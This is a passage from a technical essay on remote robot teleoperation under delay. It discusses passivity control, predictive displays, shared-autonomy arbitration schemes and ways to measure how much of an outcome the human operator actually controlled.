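With a fairly soft spring of 300 newtons per metre and a round trip of 0.1 seconds, the damping has to exceed 15 newton-seconds per metre to guarantee stability. Moving the hand at 10 centimetres per second then takes 1.5 newtons, which is hardly noticeable. With a round trip of 1.6 seconds, the same movement takes 24 newtons, about the weight of a 2.4-kilogram bag, and the operator feels this even when the robot touches nothing. Less damping may sometimes be enough to keep the system stable.

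Another method transmits mixtures of velocity and force, known as wave variables:

u = (b × velocity + force) / √(2b)
v = (b × velocity − force) / √(2b)

The power in the link equals u²/2 − v²/2. The first term is the power carried towards the robot and the second is the power carried back, and delay adds no energy to either. The designer must still choose b. A larger b conveys contact forces more strongly but makes the robot feel heavier to move. Ideally, b would be low in free space and rise just before contact.

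More recent methods track the energy balance at each end and intervene only when it would become negative. They still reduce fidelity, but less than constant damping does. *Model-Augmented Energy-Flow Reference for High-Delay Telemanipulation* (Panzirsch, Bechtel and Hulin, 2024) uses a version in which one controller weakens the force on the operator's hand and another reduces the velocity command to the robot. The robot's position then drifts from the one the operator's hand commands.

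Engineers call a link transparent if the operator feels exactly what they would feel if they touched the remote object directly. Passivity methods give up some transparency for stability, and they alter motion as well as what the operator feels. But they don't direct the motion toward any goal. They account for energy the same way whether the operator wants to open a valve or break it, so a passive link is not shared autonomy in the sense of a machine with its own policy.

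For the same reason, a stable link doesn't guarantee a good result. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (Zhou and Li, 2026) points out that passivity methods protect the exchange of forces with the operator, not the object at the other end. An operator opening the door of a free-standing cabinet can drag or tip the whole cabinet even when the link is stable, and may not notice this if the camera moves with the robot. The paper's system limits the pull to what friction and the cabinet's weight can resist, and the hand controller pushes back as the operator nears that limit. The paper calls this shared control with "contact mechanics, not a policy" as the partner.

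### Feeling a surface before the robot touches it

Model-mediated teleoperation avoids much of the problem by applying the predictor principle to touch. Sensors measure the remote surface, a computer at the operator's end builds a copy of it, and the hand controller pushes back as soon as the operator's hand reaches the copy. *Model-Mediated Teleoperation*, a survey by Xu, Cizmeci and colleagues (2016), describes the aim as both stability and transparency with any delay. In *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation*, Black and Salcudean (2024) studied a system in which an expert guides a novice's hand during an ultrasound scan. They found that the expert could feel forces sent directly over the link only with delays below about 200 milliseconds, and that longer delays needed a local model.

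The predicted forces are only as accurate as the model used to compute them. Coppens, Wösten and colleagues combine live video with predicted forces, and they list keeping the model synchronized with both the user and the robot among the main difficulties.

Panzirsch and colleagues combined a local model with an energy account at a round-trip delay of 1.6 seconds. Without the model, their robot stopped at every contact and waited a full round trip for the operator to feel the contact and press against it. With the model, the operator pressed against a virtual wall first. The robot received the energy of that push along with the movement command, and could use it to press on the real wall immediately. If the robot met an object missing from the model, it had no energy available for pushing, so it stopped and waited as before.

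This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a wrong prediction, because the prediction only allows pressing where the operator expected something. However, the main trials used printed parts whose shape the researchers already had on file, so the model was nearly perfect.

Black, Tirindelli and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, added a predicted image to the predicted touch. The robot first sweeps the ultrasound probe over the patient by itself. When the expert later moves the hand controller, the computer cuts a slice through the stored sweep at the matching angle and immediately displays it as a preview beside the real, delayed ultrasound image. Fifteen volunteers used the system to find and follow two artificial blood vessels in a training block.

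| Round-trip delay | Preview | Mean time (s) | Mental demand (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 189 | 3.5 |
| 1 s | No | 220 | 5.6 |
| 1 s | Yes | 163 | 3.8 |
| 2 s | No | 192 | 7.8 |
| 2 s | Yes | 159 | 5.6 |

The preview saved time in finding the vessels but almost none in following them with a one-second delay. People with the preview were also faster on average than people with no delay and no preview. The preview may therefore help with the search at any delay, and part of the gain is probably unrelated to delay.

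Black and colleagues accept that a real patient, unlike the training block, breathes and moves, and that pressing on the body changes the image in ways a stored sweep can't reproduce. They therefore want experts to use the preview for rough positioning and the real image for diagnosis. An error in the preview might then slow the expert down but shouldn't change the diagnosis.

### Choosing on evidence that a machine composed

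A purely predictive display doesn't change the operator's commands. The operator has the same authority as before, and probably more influence over the machine's path, because the corrections are better timed. But the operator now bases those decisions partly on a scene that the system generates.

How much this matters depends on whether an error in the scene changes the operator's choice. Panzirsch and colleagues ran a test in which it apparently did. They gave the virtual wall two thirds of the real wall's stiffness and placed it two centimetres too far away. The robot then pressed on the real wall much harder than the operator felt, which the researchers attribute to the operator moving less carefully against a surface that seemed soft. The operator decided how hard to push, but on false information, and probably wouldn't have chosen the force that resulted. This was a single demonstration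 with simulated springs, so it shows that the effect can occur but provides little evidence of how common it is.

One reply is that all remote perception is mediated. A camera selects a field of view, compression discards detail, and a force link may rescale the forces it carries. Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators*, scale forces by as much as 1 to 1000 so that a person can feel the work of a large hydraulic arm. Held and Durlach, in *Telepresence, Time Delay, and Adaptation*, suggest that even ordinary behaviour in ordinary surroundings resembles using a display. Without a predictive display, the operator has to predict. People who watch a three-second-old picture of a rover must guess where it is now, and the students in the rover experiment did this more slowly than the software.

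The reply is right that an unmediated view was never available, and that a prediction can be more accurate than the raw picture. But prediction differs from cameras and scaling in two ways. A predicted picture contains things that no sensor has recorded, whereas every part of a camera picture, however poor, comes from light that left the scene. Errors in a predicted picture can also be harder to see. Bad compression usually shows as blur or frozen blocks, but a generated road can look flawless and still omit a cyclist who is really there.

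Prediction also makes the display respond to the operator's command rather than the machine's action. If a wheel slips or the command gets lost, a phantom image of the machine still moves as the operator intended, and for one round trip the operator sees the command succeed when it hasn't. This may hardly matter with a half-second delay, but with a three-second delay the operator may already have based several more commands on the false result.

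It therefore helps to separate predictions of the machine's own motion from predictions of everything else. A prediction of the machine's motion mostly shows the result of what the operator has already decided, and the operator can check it by waiting. Predicting whether a pedestrian will walk on or stop is closer to making the driver's judgement for them. If the software draws the pedestrian on the pavement, it has already largely determined whether the driver brakes, even though the driver still operates the pedal.

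### Checking a prediction

When the real picture of a predicted moment arrives, software can compare it with the prediction and record the error. The record should give the error separately for each prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicted. Suppose a display predicts that a person at the kerb will stay there, but the person starts to walk at 1.5 metres per second just after the latest picture. The display is wrong by 0.3 metres at a horizon of 0.2 seconds, by 0.75 metres at half a second and by 4.5 metres at three seconds.

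A single average would hide this growth, and it can mislead in other ways. For small pictures, SVD's error fell from the first generated picture to the eighth. Khalil and Kwon think the model was drifting towards a vague, generic scene, which differs less from the true street than a sharp but wrong one. A more useful evaluation would measure the error in obstacle positions, report sudden events separately, and compare every figure with the same figure for the old picture.

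Operators also need to know which parts of the display are predictions. The green outline in the avatar display does this well, since nobody would mistake it for camera footage. The projected display doesn't distinguish predictions from camera footage, and it distorted the view during sharp turns. Black and colleagues keep the preview and the real image side by side, which is clear but gives the operator two pictures to watch. Generated video is the hardest case because every pixel is a prediction. One option would be to leave blank any area the camera hasn't recently covered, even if the result looks worse.

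A mark still doesn't show the operator how reliable the prediction is. A display could draw a widening area around a pedestrian to show where they might be by now, or return to the delayed picture when recent prediction errors exceed a limit. For touch, Panzirsch and colleagues mix the model's force with the delayed real force, and recommend setting the mix according to confidence in the model. They also suggest limiting the robot's force to what the operator felt. That would have prevented the excessive force on the wall, but it would have done so by altering the operator's command.

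## When the machine alters or replaces the operator's commands

A limit on the robot's force changes only a few commands. Other systems combine every command with one the machine computes, or carry out parts of the task without any command from the operator. The operator's share of control then depends on arbitration, the rule that sets how much weight the operator and the machine each get at a given moment.

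### Averaging two commands

A very common rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, call it policy blending:

executed command = (1 − α) × U + α × P

The robot's movement is a weighted average of the operator's input, U, and the movement the robot predicts the operator would want, P. The assistance weight, α, runs from 0, where the operator moves the robot alone, to 1, where the robot makes the predicted movement whatever the operator does. Suppose α is 0.3. If the operator pushes a gripper straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second and the robot predicts a movement to the left at the same speed, the gripper moves ahead at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3.

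The weight α can change during a task, and *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) shows that many older methods amount to this formula with different rules for α. For example, a robot that completes a grasp by itself sets α to 1 within a certain distance of the object. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed making α depend on how good the prediction is, and concluded after a user study that it should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

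The average of two good commands can be a bad one. Suppose the operator wants to pass a post on the right and the machine's plan passes it on the left. With equal weights, the sideways movements cancel and the gripper hits the post. With α at 0.4, the gripper moves right at only a fifth of the sideways speed the operator asked for, which may not be enough to clear the post. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, trace such failures to combining two separate decisions without evaluating the resulting action. The steering software that Schimpe and Diermeyer simulated has less of this problem because it checks the path the car will take.

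### Working out what the operator wants

To compute P, the robot needs to know the operator's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa infer it by asking how much of a detour the operator's path so far would be for each candidate goal G:

score(G) = prior probability of G × exp(−extra cost)

extra cost = cost of the path so far + cost of the best way on to G − cost of the best path from the start to G

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability for each goal. Their robot used the squared speed along the path as the cost, but distance makes a simpler example. Two cups stand 50 centimetres from a gripper and 60 centimetres apart, and each 10 centimetres of detour adds one unit of cost. After the operator moves the gripper 10 centimetres straight towards the left cup, that cup's probability is 69%, rising to 86% after 20 centimetres and 96% after 30. If the cups are only 10 centimetres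 apart, the left cup's probability is only 52% after 20 centimetres and 58% after 40, because nearly the same movement leads to both.

A robot that waits until it is sure of the goal may therefore give little help in a cluttered scene. Javdani and colleagues had people use a robot arm to spear bites of food with a fork. A system that waited for a confident prediction assisted for only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the required confidence. Their alternative keeps every goal in play and chooses the action that minimizes the expected remaining cost:

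sum over all goals of P(g) × (cost still to come if the goal is g)

The arm could then turn the fork to the right angle and move it towards the whole plate before it was clear which bite the operator wanted. People said this early help was the most useful, because positioning the fork took the most time. When the fork is directly between two bites, no movement brings it closer to both, so the system gives no help until one goal becomes more likely.

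People finished faster and used the joystick less than with the system that waited. They preferred the new method for feeding, but had no clear preference when they only had to grasp an object. The method also divides the decisions sensibly, since the person chooses the bite and the machine handles the angle and much of the approach, which most people probably don't care about while eating. In surgery, however, the angle of an instrument could be the most important decision.

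### When the robot infers the wrong goal

If the robot heads for the wrong object and the operator pushes the opposite way at the same speed, the net speed in the operator's direction is:

(1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α

With the assistance weight α at 0.3, the robot moves in the operator's direction at 40% of full speed. At 0.5 it stands still, and above 0.5 it continues towards the wrong object however hard the operator resists. An operator can overcome a large assistance weight only if resistance lowers the weight or changes the inferred goal. Delay makes the error worse, because the robot keeps heading for the wrong object until the operator's opposing command arrives.

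Dragan and Srinivasa compared "timid" assistance, which keeps α low even when the robot is confident, with "aggressive" assistance, which sets α high even when the robot isn't confident. People preferred timid assistance when the robot's prediction was wrong and aggressive assistance on tasks that were very hard to do by direct control. On easy tasks opinions differed, and some people gave up a small gain in speed to keep control of the robot.

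An operator can still complete a task when the machine guesses the goal wrong. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes a public trial in which people used a robot to pick up a cup while the "assistance" pulled it towards incorrect goals. They learned to compensate and still succeeded.

Aronson and Short also had 24 people pop bubbles on a screen, with the machine's weight set to 0, 0.5 or 1. People popped the most bubbles at a weight of 1, when their key presses didn't move the pointer directly and served only as evidence of which bubble they wanted. The formula gave the person no share of the command at that weight, yet the person could still affect which bubble the machine went for, so the weight alone doesn't measure a person's influence.

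With assistance, many players also stopped aiming at single bubbles and steered roughly toward a group. This is a problem for goal inference, which usually assumes that people give the same input with assistance as without it. If an operator pushes too far left to cancel an unwanted pull to the right, the robot may infer a goal further left than the real one. The distortion can last, because a robot that learns from its users may later treat the exaggerated push as normal behaviour.

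### Letting the delay set the weight

Delay makes an operator's commands harder for the robot to interpret. For example, a gripper is moving right along a row of valves at 5 centimetres per second, and its video takes two seconds to reach the operator. The operator sees the gripper just left of the blue valve and keeps pushing right to reach it. The gripper is actually 10 centimetres further on, past the blue valve, so the push looks to the robot like an attempt to reach the red valve beyond it. To interpret the push correctly, the robot has to compare it with the scene the operator was looking at.

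*Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Gülecyüz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for delayed feedback when predicting the operator's intent. The robot gradually learns the task from the operator's demonstrations, and the arbitration balances the operator's reduced confidence under delay against the confidence in what the robot has learned. In an experiment with 12 participants, the method improved intent prediction, task performance and the quality of the robot's resulting autonomy. *Network-aware Shared Autonomy in Bilateral Teleoperation* (Chen, Michel and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed adjusting the level of autonomy to the measured delay and jitter (variation in delay).

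Late corrections can make an error worse, which is a good reason to give the machine more weight on a slow link. But delay harms the operator's timing much more than their choice of which valve to close, and a single weight reduces the operator's influence over both. It seems better to reduce only the command's share of the movement and still count it fully as evidence of the operator's goal. A system can do this if it handles intent prediction and arbitration separately.

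A weighted average also has no setting for when neither the operator nor the robot should control the motion. The two weights still add up to 1 when the operator's picture is too old and the robot has learned too little, so the designer has to add a separate rule that stops the robot.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the weight by how uncertain the robot is about the goal. They infer the goal from the operator's joystick movements and from where the operator looks on the screen, then calculate the entropy of the result, a standard measure of how widely a probability is spread:

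H = −(sum over all goals of b(g) × log b(g)) / log n

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g and n is the number of goals. H becomes the operator's weight and 1 − H the machine's. Their robot had six objects to choose from, which gives weights like these:

| Probabilities of the six objects | Operator's weight | Machine's weight |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 0 |
| Two at 50%, the others at 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
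| One at 90%, the others at 2% each | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| One at 100% | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows a weakness. The robot can't tell which of two objects the operator wants, but the machine still gets most of the weight. Without obstacles or speed limits, the controller would steer towards this point:

H × (position the operator commands) + (1 − H) × (average position of the objects, weighted by probability)

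When two objects are equally likely to be the target, the machine's part of the formula pulls the gripper towards the point midway between them, where there may be nothing to pick up. The operator then has to move far enough towards one object to make it the more likely target.

This may not have happened often in practice. Twenty people picked items out of a box, and the robot reached 90% confidence in an object after 2.6 seconds on average. Each item took them 4.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two older methods. The machine's weight averaged 0.68, compared with 0.23 with the faster older method. People used the joystick at least 60% less than with either older method, but felt about as much in control as with the faster one, which matters for whether operators notice a loss of control. Genua and colleagues added no link delay. Looking at a stationary object means the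 same thing however old the picture is, so the method might tolerate delay fairly well until the objects start to move.

### Equal weights over a congested network

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) tested a blend over a real mobile network that they deliberately overloaded. The operator used a hand controller to steer a spaceship through a computer game running on a server at the far end of the network. The course had gates to pass through and an invisible region of "water" that slowed the ship. The operator could find the water only by the forces in the hand controller.

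The assistant was a small program that ran on the same server as the game. It had learned by trial and error to get through the course quickly while staying out of the water. Every 5 milliseconds, the server combined its command with the operator's:

executed command = 0.5 × (latest operator command to arrive) + 0.5 × (assistant's command now)

One trained operator completed 104 sessions in one day, 47 without the assistant and 57 with it. The screen showed the current round-trip time and whether the assistant was on. In one condition the network stayed congested but gave priority to the game's traffic.

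| Network | Median round trip (ms) | Slowest 5% of round trips (ms) | Mean time alone (s) | Mean time with assistance (s) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongested | 15 | Over 22 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 16.8% |
| Congested | 113 | Over 495 | 45.4 | 36.1 | 20.6% |
| Congested, with priority | 16 | Over 22 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 15.5% |

The assistant also cut the time spent in the water by about 40% in every condition.

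Most of this benefit has little to do with delay. The assistant saved 6.8 seconds on the uncongested network and 9.3 seconds on the congested one, so the saving was only about 2.5 seconds larger with congestion. Practice may explain part of that difference, because the operator's unassisted sessions on the congested network were the first of the day. The network may explain another part. The round trip grew by about 5.5 milliseconds for every second that a congested session lasted, so shorter sessions also had less delay. There was only one operator, so the percentages may not hold for anyone else.

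Kokkinis and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 as a neutral setting that "preserves substantial operator authority". This gave the two commands equal weight, but the assistant's command was based on better information about whether the ship was in the water at that moment. The assistant responded to the ship's current state. The operator responded to a state that had already crossed the network, and the operator's command then had to cross back. At its top speed of 30 units per second, the ship travels about 3 units in the median congested round trip and 15 units in a round trip of half a second.

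On other questions, the operator had better information. The assistant received only four numbers: the ship's speed and the force on it, each in two directions. It had no picture and had trained on a course without gates, so a gate could affect its command only after the ship hit it. The operator had to steer through the gates and could see them coming even in a delayed picture, but controlled only half of the command.

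The assistant's half also reflected a preference the researchers had chosen. Training penalized each second in the water 20 times as heavily as a second of elapsed time. An operator in a hurry might accept a short cut through the water, but the assistant would steer away from it.

As the row with priority shows, giving priority to the game's traffic brought the operator's unassisted time back to the uncongested level without changing any of the operator's commands. The assistant made the ship even faster, but it did so by taking half of the steering. Where the network can be fixed, an operator can have both low delay and full authority.

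### Steering a pretrained robot model

Kokkinis and colleagues trained their assistant for one game. Developers can now also blend an operator's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, did this without retraining the model. They compared three rules for the machine's weight while the person was giving a command. Takeover sets it to 0, an equal blend sets it to 0.5, and an agreement rule calculates it from the angle θ between the two movements:

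α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The model had full control whenever the person gave no command. Fourteen people tried the system in simulation and 13 on a real arm, which they watched through a webcam while they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup.

| Rule | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
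| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, the person and the model together did far better than either alone, and people gave commands less than half of the time. In simulation, blending the person's and the model's commands equally brought no improvement. Zhou and colleagues note that one of the simulated tasks required the person to keep moving against the model, and at equal weights, opposite commands of the same size cancel out.

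The agreement rule solves that problem because the machine's weight drops to almost 0 when the person pushes in the opposite direction. But the rule responds too little to smaller disagreements. If the person's movement differs from the machine's by 60 degrees, the machine still has 95% of the weight, and with commands of equal speed the arm turns only about 2 degrees toward the person's direction. A person who wants a moderate change of direction has to exaggerate it. Takeover avoids this because it never averages the two commands, which may be why it did best on the real arm.

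After a person opened or closed the gripper on the real arm, the model could not reverse that action for five seconds. This exception is sensible because "open" and "closed" cannot be meaningfully averaged, and a dropped object can end the task.

Zhou and colleagues measured only about 15 milliseconds of latency between the controller and the arm. On a worse link, it could become dangerous to give the model full control whenever no command arrives. Commands may be absent because the operator is satisfied with what the robot is doing or because the connection has failed. Unless the software can distinguish these cases, the model gets full control when the operator cannot intervene. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can fail when the model is confidently wrong.

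One expert user with quadriplegia tested the system at home. On the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with assistance and just as successful, but he still ranked direct control first and found it less work. His expertise or his lack of training with the assistance may explain why.

Machines can also assist while making fewer of the decisions. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, start from the operator's command and add a learned correction of limited size. Sixteen people used the system to mesh gears, thread nuts and insert pegs with less than a millimetre of clearance. Novices succeeded more often, and experienced operators worked faster. The machine doesn't follow a separate plan, so it can shift the gripper slightly from where the operator puts it but can't move it to another object. This suits precise work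 on a delayed link, where the operator can still find the right hole but feedback arrives too late to guide the last millimetre by feel.

### Guidance that the operator can feel

In all of these blends, software changes the command after it has left the operator's hand. In haptic shared control, the machine acts earlier, using motors to push the hand controller towards the movement it selects. The operator pushes too, and the robot follows the controller. Smisek (2017), in *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, argues that operators who keep contributing in this way also keep their skills and their awareness of the situation. They can feel which way the machine is pushing and push back if they disagree.

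The strength of the guidance determines how much authority the machine has. Most people could easily overcome a push of 2 newtons but would struggle to resist 50 for long. The effect also depends on how stiffly the operator holds the controller. Smisek measured this stiffness and adjusted the guidance to suit a relaxed arm, which reduced physical and mental workload.

No fixed strength of guidance is right for every situation, because the guidance is sometimes wrong. Smisek therefore varied the strength with the operator's grip. A tight grip could mean that the operator wants to overrule the machine or wants more support against a disturbance, so Smisek tested both weakening and strengthening the guidance as the grip tightened. Adjusting to grip improved performance compared with both manual control and weak fixed guidance, and it made incorrect guidance much easier to overcome.

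But an operator who feels the guidance can't always tell when it is wrong. Smisek found that guidance forces can combine with the real contact forces and hide the machine's errors. Suppose the machine's map puts a hole 5 millimetres too far to the left, and the guidance pulls the peg left against the edge of the real hole. The edge pushes back to the right, and the two forces partly cancel in the operator's hand. The operator then feels little while the robot presses hard on the edge.

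Because of the delay, guidance forces sent from the far end reach the operator's hand late, when they may no longer fit the movement. Smisek found that calculating the guidance at the operator's end improved performance, especially with slow or distant robots. Like predicted forces, guidance calculated this way depends on a local model of the remote scene.

The spaceship experiment included both kinds of assistance. With or without the assistant, a force of up to 2 newtons pushed the operator's hand away from the water, and the operator could resist it. The assistant's half of the command did not pass through the operator's hand, so the operator could not stop it by pushing back.

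### Handing over whole stretches of the task

A system can alternate full control between the operator and the machine during a task instead of averaging their commands. In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) built a program that decides when to switch. It runs on the robot, so it keeps working when the link fails. It monitors the link's delay, jitter and lost packets, the arm's position, and a camera-based estimate of whether the task is progressing. It uses these to predict when an expert would hand over control, and each accepted prediction triggers a switch.

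A robot arm had to put oranges on a plate in simulation and yellow toy ducks on a plate in reality. The link quality changed every eight seconds, ranging from a 50-millisecond round trip with no losses to a link that delivered no commands. Each method had ten trials in each setting.

| | Operator alone | Robot alone | TEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Success, real robot | 100% | 50% | 90% |
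| Operator's share of control steps, simulation | 100% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Operator's share of control steps, real robot | 100% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Mean time of successful runs, simulation | 15.3 s | 33.4 s | 45.2 s |
| Mean time of successful runs, real robot | 28.3 s | 59.5 s | 63.7 s |
| *Estimated operator time, simulation* | *15 s* | *0 s* | *9 s* |
| *Estimated operator time, real robot* | *28 s* | *0 s* | *17 s* |

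With TEAR, the operator controlled the real robot for about 17 seconds per run, around 40% less than the 28 seconds needed when working alone. The operator's share of the steps fell by 73%, but the runs took more than twice as long. The 17-second figure comes from multiplying the operator's share by the running time, and it is rough because the shares cover all the runs and the times only the successful ones. If the operator also has to watch for the other 46 seconds in case the robot needs help, TEAR takes up more of their time than doing the whole task by hand.

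Ten trials are too few to establish the success rates precisely. Nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, and five out of ten with 24% to 76%. The operator working alone was also the fastest and at least as successful, even on the impaired link. On this evidence, TEAR mainly reduces dependence on a continuous connection.

The program was not very good at predicting when an expert would switch control. In ten recorded simulation runs, it predicted two of the seven expert handovers, a recall of 0.286. It made six predictions, four of which matched no expert handover. In the trials on the real robot, the program switched control 18 times, and human supervisors switched it manually four more times, in two of the ten runs. The robot therefore reached its 90% success rate with some human help in deciding who should be in control.

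Its evidence was also much better for handovers to the robot than for handovers back to the operator. Delay, jitter and losses had all clearly risen before experts gave the robot control, but none of the camera-based signs of trouble had changed significantly before they gave it back. A program that learns from such examples is likely to be better at recognizing when to take control from the operator than when to return it.

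In TEAR, the operator has full control of the arm at times, but software on the robot decides when those times begin and end. A mistaken switch can take control from the operator in the middle of a grasp, and on the real robot the software must then wait about two thirds of a second before it can switch back. An operator who can't overrule the switch has control only as long as the software allows it. But if the operator decided when to switch, the arm would be left waiting for a command that couldn't arrive whenever the link was down.

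Under supervisory control, the operators of a distant spacecraft or rover decide in advance when control will pass between them and the machine. Because of the signal delay to Mars, a team on Earth that waits for each reply can complete only 12 to 55 exchanges in eight hours. Each message therefore has to cover many decisions, including the conditions under which the rover should stop. The rover makes every decision the plan leaves open, and the system doesn't average its commands with the team's. A stopping condition that people wrote beforehand is also easier to inspect than a learned prediction of what an expert would do. But if the plan omits a hazard, the team can't add it until the rover has already encountered it.

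Another option is to move the operator closer to the robot. Smisek's research contributed to METERON, a European Space Agency project in which an astronaut on the International Space Station operated a robot on the ground. An astronaut orbiting Mars could use the same arrangement to steer a rover directly and make the corrections that a team on Earth has to leave to the machine.

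## Measuring how much of the outcome the operator determined

Engineers need a measure of control to say how much more of it an astronaut orbiting Mars would have over a rover than a team on Earth would. The available measures can give very different results for the same operator.

Suppose a remote vehicle meets 100 obstacles. At each one, its software recommends passing on the left or the right, and the operator then chooses a side. The software recommends each side equally often. The vehicle always goes where the operator chose, and the operator follows the recommendation 95 times.

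| Measure | Operator's share | Data needed | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance weight | 1 − α | The controller's settings over time | 100% |
| Time under human command | Time under human command / total time | A log of who was in command | 100% |
| Commands executed | Operator commands executed unchanged / operator commands given | Both sets of commands | 100% |
| Counterfactual replay | Change in the outcome when only the operator's input changes | A full log, the machine's software and a model of the surroundings | 5% or 100% |
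| Information-based responsibility | H(outcome, given what the machine sensed and chose) / H(outcome) | Many recorded cases | 29% |

The three results of 100% describe authority, because the vehicle executed the operator's choice every time. Counterfactual replay and the information-based measure describe influence. Replay gives 100% if it replaces each of the operator's choices with the opposite one, and 5% if it replaces each with the recommended one.

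### What a controller's log can show

The assistance weight α is the easiest figure to obtain, but a single published value can be misleading if the weight changes during operation. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people guided a legged robot with a joystick, and the weight was 0.3 while they gave no command but dropped to 0.1 whenever they moved the joystick.

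Even an accurate blending weight may describe only part of the command. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The system blended the person's and the machine's commands to set the arm's direction, but it took the speed from the person's joystick, and the arm stopped when the person let go. When the machine's weight, α, was 1, the machine chose the whole path, but the person still decided when the arm moved and how fast.

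The share of time under human command can overstate the operator's role when the machine does the difficult part while the person is still giving commands. Sha and colleagues told their participants to make the large movements and leave small errors to the software, which would complete an insertion once the robot was close to the hole. A log would record the person as in command throughout, even though the software did the part that needed the most precision.

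Engineers often treat a low share of human input as a success, because it means less work for the operator. *Adaptor* (2026) describes a system that completes a task after a partial demonstration, and its "teleoperation time" counts only active human input, not the time the robot works alone. Genua and colleagues aimed to reduce both the operator's input and the time per item. These are reasonable aims, but someone who had to show that a human controlled the robot would want a high share of human input, or at least an explanation of why a low one didn't matter.

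The share of commands executed counts every command equally. An operator who sends a command every 50 milliseconds sends 12,000 during a ten-minute drive. If the software overrides the steering for two seconds beside a parked van, it changes 40 of them, and the operator's share is still 99.7%. The share can also be too low, because it counts every change against the operator, including changes that serve the operator's aim, such as Ding and Eskandarian's corrections for wind and slopes.

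Counting commands as changed or unchanged also ignores how much they changed. Collier and colleagues instead calculate the angle between the operator's command and the executed one:

angle = arctan2(|executed × commanded|, executed · commanded)

If the operator commands motion straight ahead with a weight of 0.7, and the machine commands motion left at the same speed with a weight of 0.3, the angle between the operator's command and the robot's motion is 23 degrees. The angle can be calculated while the robot moves, so it is useful for spotting disagreements between the operator and the machine. But it ignores changes in speed, and it is undefined when the two commands cancel and the robot stands still.

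A related measure compares paths instead of commands. In their driving simulator, George and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from the path the automation meant to follow. A distance of zero could mean that the driver had stopped paying attention or liked the path. Neither this distance nor the number of times drivers took over was detectably related to how responsible they felt.

### A constructed example with two targets

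The numbers in this example come from a calculation made for this text, not from an experiment. An operator and a machine steer the same vehicle sideways towards targets 1 metre apart. Each corrects in proportion to the error it sees, and the vehicle executes the average of the two commands:

sideways speed = 0.5 × k_M × (machine's target − position the machine sees) + 0.5 × k_O × (operator's target − position the operator sees)

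The gains k_M and k_O set how strongly each one corrects. Each equals 0.785 divided by that party's own total delay, the rule that gives a 45-degree phase margin in the crossover model. The vehicle comes to rest where the two commands cancel. Since it is then standing still, both parties see its true position, and only the gains matter:

distance from the machine's target = k_O / (k_M + k_O) × 1 metre

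The machine has a delay of 0.05 seconds, so its gain is 15.7 per second.

| Operator's total delay | Operator's gain (per second) | Declared weights | Where the vehicle settles, from the machine's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 15.7 | Half and half | 50 cm |
| 0.2 s | 3.93 | Half and half | 20 cm |
| 0.7 s | 1.12 | Half and half | 6.7 cm |
| 3.2 s | 0.25 | Half and half | 1.5 cm |

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, about that of a person with no link, the vehicle settles 20% of the way from the machine's target to the operator's. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it settles only 6.7% of the way. The declared weight is the same in all four rows, so reporting only the weight would make the operator's control look equal in each.

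The result assumes that the targets don't move, the vehicle responds to commands immediately, and its speed is unlimited. It also assumes that neither party reacts to the other's behaviour or pushes harder when an error persists.

The most important assumption is that the operator doesn't raise the gain. An operator who kept the old gain of 3.93 despite the longer delay would still pull the vehicle 20% of the way. That gain would make the vehicle swing back and forth if the operator were driving alone, but in this blend it would stay stable because the machine's fast corrections dominate. A real operator might discover this and regain some influence, or might respond cautiously out of habit.

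An operator could also aim past the real target, as people learned to do in Aronson and Short's public trial. If the operator's target were 1 metre from the machine's and the delay were 0.7 seconds, the operator would have to aim at a point 15 metres from the machine's target to make the vehicle stop at their own. The spaceship that Kokkinis and colleagues tested also combined equal weights with unequal delays, but these percentages don't apply to it because its assistant followed a learned strategy.

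### Replaying an event with a different operator input

Rerunning the event with a different operator input shows more directly how much the operator affected the outcome. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) formalizes this method. An investigator uses the record to infer the circumstances nobody controlled, such as the wind, and keeps those fixed. They then change one variable and recalculate everything that depends on it.

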